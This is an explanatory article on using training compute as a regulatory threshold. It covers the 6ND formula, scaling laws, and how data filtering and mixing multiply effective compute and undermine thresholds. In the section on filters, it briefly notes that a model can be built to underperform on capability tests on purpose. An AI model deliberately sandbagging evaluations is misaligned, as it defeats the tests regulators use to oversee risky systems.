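# Training compute as a regulatory threshold when data quality varies

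## Training compute and why laws use it as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States use it to identify models that deserve extra oversight. A developer whose training run exceeds a set number of operations, known as a compute threshold, takes on extra legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The main US threshold is 10²⁶, a figure introduced by a 2023 executive order that is no longer in force.

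Regulators want to know what a model can do and what harm could follow. Both are hard to measure, so laws use a more easily measured proxy, the number of operations used in training. This count is useful only to the extent that a given amount of compute produces a fairly predictable level of ability. Training data is one of the things that can make ability less predictable, because two developers can use the same number of operations on text of very different quality and end up with very different models.

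### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not the number per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed.

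A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together predict what comes next in a text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Post-training then teaches particular tasks and behaviour, such as following instructions, reasoning through a problem and refusing certain requests. Pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. Post-training for reasoning has since grown much faster than pretraining.

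A short formula gives the compute for pretraining. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so four more. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6ND

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 6ND shortcut, which multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a seventeenth of the EU threshold, and would take a single A100 at full speed some 3,100 weeks. For six smaller models, Hoffmann and colleagues also added up the operations in each part of the network,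 and the totals never differed from 6ND by more than about 10 percent. The shortcut is therefore accurate enough for thresholds that are a factor of ten apart.

The formula for training compute doesn't depend on the content of the tokens, so training a given model on a trillion tokens of duplicated web pages takes as much compute as training it on a trillion tokens of careful textbook prose.

### From compute to loss

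Developers track pretraining by its loss, the model's average error in predicting text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted power laws that tie loss to model size and length of training. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that is still in standard use:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a sentence. A/Nᵃ is the error added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the error added by learning from a finite amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With those exponents, doubling the parameters reduces A/Nᵃ by about a fifth, and doubling the tokens reduces B/Dᵇ by a little less than a fifth. Under this formula, each further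 doubling reduces the error by a smaller amount, but never by zero.

For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, used much the same compute but trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99. Chinchilla also beat Gopher across a large range of tests. Chinchilla did better because its compute was split better between model size and tokens, even without a change in the quality of the text.

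The exact constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, re-estimated A at 482, with a standard error of about 125, and found that the published constants fit the data badly. The practical advice has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) still found that the best split is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (September 2026) still used the same five-constant formula together with C ≈ 6ND.

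For a regulator, the more serious limit is that all five constants were fitted to one kind of data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on MassiveText, a mixture of about 45 percent filtered web pages and 30 percent books, with the rest made up of news, more web text, code and a little Wikipedia. D counts tokens from that mixture, and a different mixture can change E, B and b. They repeated part of the work on a different web collection and on computer code, found nearly the same best split between parameters and tokens, and concluded that their results do not depend on the dataset. That conclusion is fair for the split, but it does not show that a FLOP used on one dataset produces as much ability as a FLOP used on another, which a compute threshold depends on. Comparing the losses does not settle this either, because the lowest achievable loss differs between code and prose.

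### The argument for a threshold

Spelled out, the case for using compute as a legal trigger needs five premises.

1. More training compute lowers a model's loss.
2. Lower loss brings broader capability.
3. Greater capability brings greater risk.
4. Developers need roughly equal compute to reach equal capability.
5. Developers can count compute before training ends, and outsiders can check the count.

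The link from compute to loss is the best supported, as long as the developer keeps to one training recipe and splits the compute budget sensibly. The link from loss to capability is less reliable because loss is an average over all kinds of text, while regulators worry about particular abilities, such as writing code that breaks into a network. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some abilities appear to emerge suddenly and that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, though further scaling restored the usual pattern on some of them.

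Scores on broad exams track compute more regularly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examines 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. With release period and developer held fixed, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent, after correction for guessing.

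Heim and Koessler give two reasons why more capable models should be riskier. Many abilities are useful to attackers as well as defenders, and people rely more heavily on more capable models, so a failure does more damage. But they also stress that risk depends heavily on circumstances outside the model, which training compute does not measure. These include how many people want to misuse the model, whether AI helps defence more than attack, and how well institutions cope.

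A single compute threshold for every developer assumes that equal compute produces equal capability, though this premise is seldom stated outright. Heim and Koessler come closest to stating it when they argue that a threshold is hard to evade. With a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold also cuts capability, and so gains little. This argument holds for one developer with a fixed training method, but it doesn't address a competitor with a better method, which can include better data. Differences in data quality therefore challenge this premise more directly than they do the other four.

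Compute's clearest practical advantage over the alternatives is that it can be counted. Developers know N and D before they start, because a run at 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million in computing alone, by Heim and Koessler's estimate, and has to be budgeted in advance. Cloud companies could check developers' figures, since they can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or code, but this check is still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the rules it reviewed rely on self-reported figures, and that none of the jurisdictions had set up an independent technical way to verify them.

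### A filter, or a measure of risk?

Heim and Koessler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, but argue that it is the best available first filter for deciding which models a regulator should look at. Such a filter has to be inexpensive to apply, work early, and treat everyone the same way. Capability tests are more closely tied to risk, but they can't be run until there is a model to test, small changes in prompting can shift the results, and a developer can build a model that underperforms on purpose. User numbers are available only after release.

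So they propose two stages. Compute selects the models that call for notification, testing and risk assessment, and the test results then determine which safeguards the developer must keep. The developer may drop any precaution the tests show to be unnecessary. They point to a similar arrangement in the EU's Digital Services Act, which selects very large online platforms by a threshold of 45 million monthly users and then requires them to assess their risks. Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold keeps the burden on companies that can bear it.

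Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known objection to compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker holds that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and expects current thresholds to fail. Better data can replace compute, since a developer who removes duplicates and weak text can reach the same performance with less training. Tool use, or letting a model reason at greater length when it answers, adds ability with little or no extra training compute. Scaling laws predict loss, but attempts to predict when specific abilities will appear have a poor record. Hooker adds that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short companion for policymakers, divides the objection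 into two claims, that compute does not determine capability and that capability does not determine risk.

Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameters, while the laws set thresholds in FLOP. The essay shows small models overtaking large ones on a public leaderboard, where the best scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. It also cites the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beating the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. But by C ≈ 6ND, a small model trained on a lot of text may have used as much compute as a much larger one trained on little. Part of the trend therefore reflects Chinchilla's finding that a smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one, and the leaderboard alone cannot show how much of the rest came from better data.

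Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of the critics' facts but dispute their conclusions. Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about the function that a threshold can and should serve. If regulators use compute only to choose which models to test, its weakness as a measure of risk does less harm. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, and only the largest companies could afford to comply. This is a good argument against testing every model, but it is weaker against Hooker's proposal to rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. Hooker's approach would still require someone to collect those measures for all the models first.

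More recent work tends to give compute thresholds a limited role. *Beyond Training* (2026) keeps them as "a useful pre-screen" but denies that they amount to a system of governance for what happens after training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong. The defenders seem to have the stronger argument about what a threshold is for. But even an initial filter has to catch most of the models it is meant to catch, and Hooker's worry that the relationship between compute and risk is changing has more force on that point.

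### Drift and spread

A compute threshold can miss a model that has the capability the regulator is worried about (a false negative) or cover one that lacks it (a false positive). The two-stage design handles false positives well, because testing reveals them and the developer bears only the cost of the tests and some temporary precautions. It does not address false negatives, because nobody is required to test a model below the threshold.

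How often these errors occur depends on drift and spread. Drift is the fall over time, shared by all developers, in the compute needed for a given capability. Spread is the difference between developers in the compute they need for the same capability at one date.

Regulators can correct for drift, in which all developers become more efficient together, by lowering the compute threshold, but no single threshold can correct for spread, in which developers differ in efficiency at the same time. Suppose a worrying capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP with some reference recipe, so that a developer whose recipe is m times as efficient needs 10²⁵/m. If there is only drift, m grows equally for everyone, and when it reaches 10, a threshold of 10²⁴ again separates the models that have the capability from those that do not. Now suppose that, on the same day, m is 1 for one developer and 40 for another. A threshold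 of 10²⁵ misses every model that the efficient developer trains with between 2.5 × 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, although all of them have the capability. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 × 10²³ catches those models, but it also catches the other developer's models in the same range, none of which has the capability. Any threshold in between gives some errors of each kind.

Estimates of drift, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability, are high and very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, puts it at around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gets its higher figure by tracking the model that has reached each level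 of capability with the least compute so far. That method follows whichever developer is most efficient at the time, so it probably counts some of the spread between developers as drift.

When the relationship between compute and capability drifts, the direction in which a regulator should move the threshold depends on the law's aim. The threshold should fall if the aim is to catch a fixed level of capability, and rise if the aim is to watch the few most advanced models. In the second case, a fixed threshold would cover too many models as more of them pass it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Many of those 165 would be false positives for a law about the frontier, but far fewer would be for a law about a fixed capability. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes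 thresholds as a way to match the models a policy covers to its purpose, so someone has to decide the purpose before setting the threshold.

Mertens and colleagues come closest to measuring drift and spread separately. They model each score as

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

and convert each effect into an equivalent amount of compute by dividing it by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result. The period effect, 0.69, becomes a factor of 7.5. That is the drift between their first period, which ended in September 2023, and their last, which began in July 2024. The developer effects, measured against a baseline of small developers, run from a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 60 for Microsoft. The remainder varies widely as well: among models from the same company, after adjustment for release period, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency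 gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. On these figures, spread is larger than a year or more of drift.

These numbers do not measure data quality, because the developer effect combines good datasets with fine-tuning, engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers. The remainder includes specialisation for particular tasks. A company that trains towards the benchmark will also look efficient. On a mathematics test, the gap within companies widens to 186-fold. The study leaves out reasoning models, and its compute figures for the large proprietary models are outside estimates. Still, even gaps far smaller than 41-fold would cast doubt on the premise that equal capability takes roughly equal compute. Ho says it is "clearly false" that software quality is the same in every lab, as an earlier model of his assumed.

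The same study contains the best evidence for defenders of compute thresholds. When Mertens and colleagues broke down the scores of the top models in their first and last periods, compute accounted for roughly 80 to 90 percent of performance. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between those two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which far outweighs even a 60-fold advantage in efficiency. A threshold near the top of the compute range should therefore catch most of the strongest new models. A lower threshold is much less dependable, because the compute major developers used to reach a modest score of 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period. Even at the top, newer models don't always use more compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5 because the company had put its effort into post-training a smaller model.

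## How filtering and mixing data change capability per unit of compute

The developer effects that Mertens and colleagues estimated do not show how much of each company's advantage came from its data. Isolating the data's contribution requires training models with the same design, training program and compute on different text, then comparing them on the same tests. Two projects alone have trained more than 900 models this way since 2024. In the better experiments, careful selection of the text improves results about as much as multiplying the compute by roughly two to five. But nearly all of these runs are far smaller than those the laws cover, and it is hard to tell how much of the gain remains at that size.

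### What counts as good data

Data quality here means usefulness per token for a stated test. One text is better than another if a model trained on the same number of tokens from it does better on that test. The definition includes the test because the ranking of texts depends on it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, reports how large this effect can be. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), scores web pages by their similarity to a benchmark's practice questions and keeps the top tenth. They trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens each, changing only the benchmark used to filter the pages. The model trained on pages chosen to resemble MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, got 53 percent of MMLU questions right. The model trained on pages chosen to resemble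 PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, got 27 percent of the MMLU questions right, barely better than guessing among four answers. On PIQA, the model trained on PIQA-like pages scored 83 percent and the one trained on MMLU-like pages scored 74 percent.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in identifying good training text.

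Developers raise data quality by removing duplicates, filtering out weak documents, setting the mixture of sources, and choosing the order in which the model trains on them. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents all four steps for a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules against spam, garbled text, very short pages and languages other than English removed about 85 percent of them. Two thirds of the remaining 38.7 billion were exact copies of other pages. Removing these, along with near-copies and repeated passages, left 9.7 billion documents.

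A small classifier then gave every document a quality score, and the team sorted the collection into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each. In the sampling example in *Olmo 3*, the team discards the bottom 40 percent of a topic and includes the top 5 percent seven times. Web pages make up 76 percent of the final 5.9 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 14 percent and code 7 percent. The team repeated code and mathematical web pages, so the mixture has three times as many code tokens as the underlying collection and more than four times as many tokens from mathematical web pages.

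Training in stages changes the order in which a model sees data. After the main run, the model trains on another 100 billion tokens of the best material, much of it machine-written, with a large share of mathematics, code and question answering. This last stage changes the content of the data as well as its timing, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

### The compute multiplier

A compute multiplier measures the value of a better dataset by how many times more compute a developer would need to get the same result with a reference dataset.

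Suppose that each token of a curated dataset is worth q tokens of ordinary text. In the loss formula, D then becomes qD:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/(qD)ᵇ

Take any run on the curated data, with N parameters and D tokens. It costs 6ND operations. An ordinary run that trains the same model on qD tokens reaches exactly the same loss and costs 6N(qD), which is q times as much. This pairing works for every model size and in both directions, so it also holds for the best split between size and data:

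best loss with compute C on curated data = best loss with compute qC on ordinary data

The compute multiplier is therefore q. With q = 3, a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP matches an ordinary run of 1.2 × 10²⁵. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ordinary run trains a model of about 316 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion tokens. The curated run trains a model of the same size on 2.1 trillion. The ordinary run exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the curated run uses 40 percent of that amount, although the two models are equally good by this measure. To get the full benefit, the developer has to train on about 7 tokens per parameter instead of 20, because each curated token is worth three ordinary ones.

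Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, give some theoretical support for trading data quality against quantity. They assign each dataset a quality Q between 0 and 1, so that a dataset with a tenth of its tokens corrupted has Q = 0.9. They write the data term of the loss as B/(DᵇQᵍ), where D is the number of tokens and g is a fitted exponent. Each token is then worth Q raised to the power g/b clean tokens. They trained translation and language models on three volumes of data at seven levels of added noise, and the loss followed the formula. Added noise is an easier case than real web data, where pages also differ in subject and style.

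The derivation holds only if curation changes the value of a token and no other part of the formula. If curation also changes the exponent b, the multiplier depends on the size of the run. For example, if b fell from 0.28 to 0.25, a threefold advantage would shrink to about 1.4-fold after a thousandfold increase in tokens, while a rise in b would make the advantage grow. Curation can also shift E, the floor under the loss, because a narrow dataset may leave out things that the test requires. A multiplier can't describe the resulting gap because more compute would never close it. The derivation also requires enough good text, since a developer who runs out must repeat it or add worse material, and both lower q.

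### What the controlled comparisons found

Losses on different kinds of text are not comparable, so experimenters usually measure how well each model predicts the correct answers to benchmark questions. They measure this in bits per byte of answer, where lower is better, and some then convert the result into expected accuracy.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the mixing method behind Olmo 3 in *Olmix*. The developer first trains many very small models, each on a different random mixture of sources, and fits a formula to the results that predicts test performance from the proportions of the sources. The developer then picks the proportions with the best predicted performance, subject to a cap on repeating any source. Chen, Murray and colleagues tested the method on models with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens from 64 topics and sources. The best mixture reached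 the baseline's final performance in about a third of the training steps (a 3.05-fold gain), and so with about a third of the compute, since the models were the same size.

The baseline in this comparison is weak. It mixed the sources in proportion to their size, and code makes up only about 1.5 percent of the Olmo 3 collection by size, while many of the tests concern code and mathematics. Few serious developers would train a general model that way, so the gain over a sensible hand-made mixture is probably well below threefold. The gains are also uneven across tasks. When the Olmo 3 team changed only the balance of topics in its web text, the average across 54 tasks improved by 0.056 bits per byte, but 13 tasks got slightly worse.

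The Apple study is the most thorough measurement of filtering. Its researchers trained 53 models on each dataset, using from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and fitted a scaling law to each set of models. They then used these laws to calculate how much compute each dataset needed to reach the same average accuracy on ten standard tests. BETR had a multiplier of 4.7 over the same web text with only light cleaning. Its multiplier over DCLM-Baseline, a strong public standard that Li and colleagues filtered and published in 2024, was 1.8 on one web collection and 2.5 on another. Dividing 4.7 by these figures gives the older filter a multiplier of 2.6 or 1.9 over light cleaning, so anyone who downloaded the 2024 dataset could get a large part of the total gain.

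Critics of compute thresholds had made the argument before most of this evidence existed. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) criticized policy debates for ignoring data despite its clear link to performance. But their main examples don't isolate the effect of data. In one, an image model with 170 million parameters outlines objects more accurately than a model with 3 billion, but the two differ in design and purpose as well as data.

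In 2023, *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al.) popularized the idea that a small amount of excellent text could replace much more ordinary text. The paper presented phi-1, a small programming model from Microsoft trained on both filtered code and textbook-style material written by another model. Because phi-1 was trained on both, its success does not show how much filtering alone contributes.

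Li and colleagues released 240 trillion tokens of raw web text with fixed training recipes at five scales, and ran 416 experiments in which only the data changed. Their best filter was a simple word-based classifier trained to tell good examples from random web pages, and the choice of good examples had a large effect. When the examples came from Wikipedia, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text averaged 35.7 across 22 tests. With the same compute, the average rose to 41.0 when the examples came from a set of instructions and answers and a forum where people explain things in plain language.

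The project's best-known figure comes from a looser comparison with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline. The smaller model scored 64 percent on MMLU, against 66 for Llama 3 8B, and came within a point of it on an average of 53 tasks. The compute ratio does not isolate the effect of data, because the two models also differ in size and training recipe, and Meta did not publish its dataset. Llama 3 8B was also trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far into the range where more tokens add little, so a model trained on fewer tokens per parameter will look efficient whatever its data. Li and colleagues add that models trained on their dataset were weaker at code and mathematics.

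*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports a cleaner result that applies more narrowly. A Llama 3 model graded 460,000 web pages for educational value, and a classifier trained to imitate those grades selected 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. The researchers then trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from several datasets. Training on the educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the next best open dataset, Matrix, required about 300 billion, roughly eight times as many. However, MMLU resembles a school exam, and the filter selected school-like text. The model trained on the unfiltered version better predicted posts from Reddit and several other forums.

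The same team found that removing more duplicates does not always help. When they removed near-copies across all 96 snapshots of the web, up to 90 percent of the oldest snapshots disappeared, and the resulting model was hardly better than one trained with the duplicates left in. In one old snapshot, the remaining pages were worse than the removed ones, with more advertising and keyword lists. Pages that many sites copy are often worth reading. The Olmo 3 team also removed duplicates across the whole collection, but avoided this problem by adding repetition back according to the quality score.

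This search takes little compute compared with a large training run. Chen and colleagues recommend training about three small models for each source plus three more, which comes to 195 models for 64 sources. At 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens each, they use about 10²⁰ FLOP in total, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. Running the FineWeb-Edu classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. Li and colleagues used 7,300 H100 hours for a training run of 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, so the classifier used roughly a thousandth of the threshold. A developer can therefore gain a multiplier of two or three while adding a negligible amount to the compute total.

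### How far the multipliers can be trusted

A model trained on pages chosen for their resemblance to a benchmark will do well on that benchmark. In the Apple study, the average of 4.7 covers results from 1.8 on Winogrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, to 10.4 on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the school science test. The researchers suggest that filtering works best when the relevant knowledge is found in particular documents, and less well for skills that draw on all kinds of text.

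Much of BETR's multiplier over DCLM-Baseline reflects better performance on the tests its filter was aimed at, with somewhat worse performance on others. In models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, BETR with its filter aimed at the ten standard tests beat DCLM-Baseline on those tests by 1.7 points on one web collection and 1.6 on the other. When the filter was aimed at 39 different benchmarks instead, BETR's lead on the ten fell to 0.2 and 0.7 points. The version aimed at the ten scored lower than DCLM-Baseline on the 39. BETR's advantage over lightly cleaned text depends less on which tests the filter targets.

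Olmo 3 also did better against a comparable model on tests that guided its development than on tests its developers kept aside until release, of which there were four. On the mathematics tests used in development, the 32-billion-parameter model led Marin 32B, an open model of the same size from Stanford, by 12.6 points, compared with 2.9 on the mathematics test kept aside. For code, the leads were 8.9 and 4.5 points. Point gaps on different tests are not strictly comparable, and the models differ in more than data, but a regulator has reason to discount a multiplier measured on tests the developer could see.

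Contamination, where test questions slip into the training text, explains little of the gain in the datasets that were checked. Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU from their dataset and retrained, and the MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. In the Apple study, removing overlaps lowered the score by 0.2 points. The Apple researchers did not clean the second of their two web collections, Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, because it contains rephrased text, which the usual search for matching strings of words cannot detect. The larger multiplier over DCLM-Baseline, 2.5, comes from that collection.

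Scale is a more serious problem, as the sizes of the runs make plain.

| Comparison | Largest run (FLOP) | Advantage | Differences besides data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned mixture against proportional mixture (Chen and colleagues) | 6 × 10²⁰ | 3.05 | None |
| FineWeb-Edu against Matrix, MMLU only (*The FineWeb Datasets*) | 4 × 10²¹ | About 8 | None |
| BETR against light cleaning (*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*) | 6 × 10²¹ | 4.7 | None |
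| BETR against DCLM-Baseline (same study) | 6 × 10²¹ | 1.8 or 2.5 | None |
| DCLM-trained 7B model against Llama 3 8B (Li and colleagues) | 7 × 10²³ | 6.6 | Size, training recipe |

The EU threshold is more than 1,600 times the compute of the largest training run used to measure the multipliers in controlled experiments. There is good evidence that datasets rank similarly across small scales. Li and colleagues compared ten curation methods and found a correlation of 0.84 between results for models of 400 million and 7 billion parameters, and 0.98 between 3 billion and 7 billion. Chen and colleagues found that rankings of data mixtures from proxy models with at least 15 million parameters were similar to those from billion-parameter models, while rankings from one-million-parameter proxies were unreliable. But a stable ranking doesn't show the size of the better dataset's advantage, which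 could still shrink towards nothing as runs grow.

### When good text runs short

One reason to expect some shrinkage is that strict filters leave little text. Muennighoff and colleagues studied repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and found, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, that up to four passes over the same data do almost no harm. Returns then fall quickly. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that the 2023 formula replaces D with a quantity of effective data that has a ceiling, which no number of further passes can exceed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) puts the same idea into the standard loss formula by replacing D with

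D + ηD′

where D counts fresh tokens, D′ counts repeated or derived ones, and η, between 0 and 1, is the worth of a derived token relative to a fresh one.

A developer should loosen a filter when repeating good text becomes less useful than training on fresh ordinary text. Suppose a good token is worth q ordinary ones on first reading, and another reading of it is worth a fraction η of the first. Repeating good text is then better only while qη is greater than 1. If q = 3, the developer should start letting in ordinary text once another pass is worth less than a third of the first. Larger runs need looser filters because they would otherwise repeat the good text more times. Goyal and colleagues argued in 2024, from experiments on models that link images and text, that filters should be less strict for larger compute budgets.

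The limit falls close to the legal thresholds. Keeping the top tenth of Nemotron-CC leaves 630 billion tokens. The curated run in the worked example needs 2.1 trillion, or a little over three passes, which is comfortably within the limit. A curated run that matches an ordinary one of 10²⁶ FLOP, again with q = 3, needs about 6 trillion tokens, or nearly ten passes. Developers who want a smaller model because it is cheaper to run reach the limit earlier, since they train on more tokens than the best split between model size and data requires.

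The supply of good text can grow, however. DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens, and the Olmo 3 team gathered nearly another trillion from academic PDFs. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes a collection of mathematical text from the web. The strictest version has 52 billion tokens, 5.5 times as many as the best comparable open dataset, and gives better results on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Rewriting good pages with a model adds further to the supply.

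### Does the advantage vanish at scale?

The Apple researchers found that the best filter loosens with compute even when nothing repeats. Keeping the top 3 percent of tokens was best for small runs, 10 percent at around 10²² FLOP, and 30 percent, by their fitted curves, beyond 10²³. They summarise the trend as

share to keep, in percent = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

If the formula still holds at the EU threshold, a developer training there would keep about 70 percent of the text. The share kept would reach 100 percent at roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between the EU and US thresholds. At that point the filter would remove nothing, so its multiplier would be one.

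That extrapolation goes far beyond the data. The researchers caution that another curve might fit better at extreme scales. They also found a much slower shift when they kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer, which is closer to how companies work. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) ran a similar set of trials with an ordinary quality classifier, found no clear trend after accounting for noise, and attributed the disagreement to extrapolation in the Apple study.

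Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether filtering is needed if compute is unlimited. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens of raw web text, made five filtered versions, and trained models of increasing size for increasing lengths of time. The raw text was the worst choice with little compute, but for models of 330 million parameters and up, it eventually beat all five filtered versions, including one that kept only 2 percent of the tokens. Large models could even learn something from pages whose words had been shuffled. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that a small model has to split its limited capacity between good and bad text, while a large one has room for both.

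To project the crossing point for the full 240 trillion tokens, they repeated the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extended the trend. Raw text should overtake text from a moderately strict filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the US threshold and about 2,000 times their estimate of the largest pretraining runs. The projection extrapolates far beyond the small samples, and it concerns loss on three text collections rather than test scores. It is still hard to reconcile with filters becoming useless at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Part of the conflict may come from the studies' different starting data, since Apple's collections already excluded spam and foreign-language pages.

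These results suggest that filtering still increases capability per unit of compute at the scale of today's thresholds, but perhaps by less than the factor of 4.7 measured on small runs. A multiplier of two or three for general ability seems a reasonable working figure at 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody has published a controlled experiment that would confirm it, which would require several training runs of that size.

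### Drift or spread

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that if every developer soon adopts the same curation methods, better data will raise capability per unit of compute for all of them rather than widen the differences between them. Regulators can correct for that by moving the threshold.

Any competent developer now does basic filtering. Li and colleagues published their data and code, and the Olmo 3 team followed their cleaning steps closely. FineWeb-Edu is a public reproduction of a technique that Meta and Microsoft had used privately for Llama 3 and Phi-3. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a small model from another developer, describes a familiar procedure in which a strong model labels sample documents, a smaller one learns to apply the labels, and the top-ranked text, 12.5 trillion tokens in this case, is used for training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports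 that Nvidia trained only on the upper quality tiers of its English web data.

Copying a recipe doesn't guarantee a good result. Nvidia's team discovered after training had begun that their classifiers were giving high scores to uninformative translated pages, such as advertisements and small talk. Removing about 10.6 percent of the tokens in that part of the data slightly improved the results. The best public methods also keep improving. BETR appeared a year after DCLM-Baseline and needed about half as much compute to match it on the tests BETR targeted. The largest companies publish little about their data, so outsiders cannot tell how far ahead of the public methods they are.

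Broader evidence also suggests lasting differences between developers. In Mertens and colleagues' analysis of variation in model scores, progress shared by all developers accounted for 3 to 10 percent of the variation, depending on the sample, and differences between developers for 14 to 34 percent. Another 32 to 47 percent came from differences between individual models that compute, date and developer did not explain. Data is only one of the factors behind these figures, but if methods spread quickly and evenly, differences between developers would account for less of the variation.

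For general ability, most of the gain from filtering and mixing human-written text probably becomes industry-wide drift within a year or two, and the remaining difference between competent developers at any one date is more likely a factor of two or three than of ten. If the factor is 2.5 and the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, models trained with between 4 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP can fall below the threshold yet match ordinary models above it. A regulator could cover this narrow band by setting the threshold somewhat low and accepting some false positives. The band is much wider for a developer who curates data for one ability. At the tenfold multiplier that BETR reached on its best single test, it would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3's largest model.

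## Synthetic data and distillation

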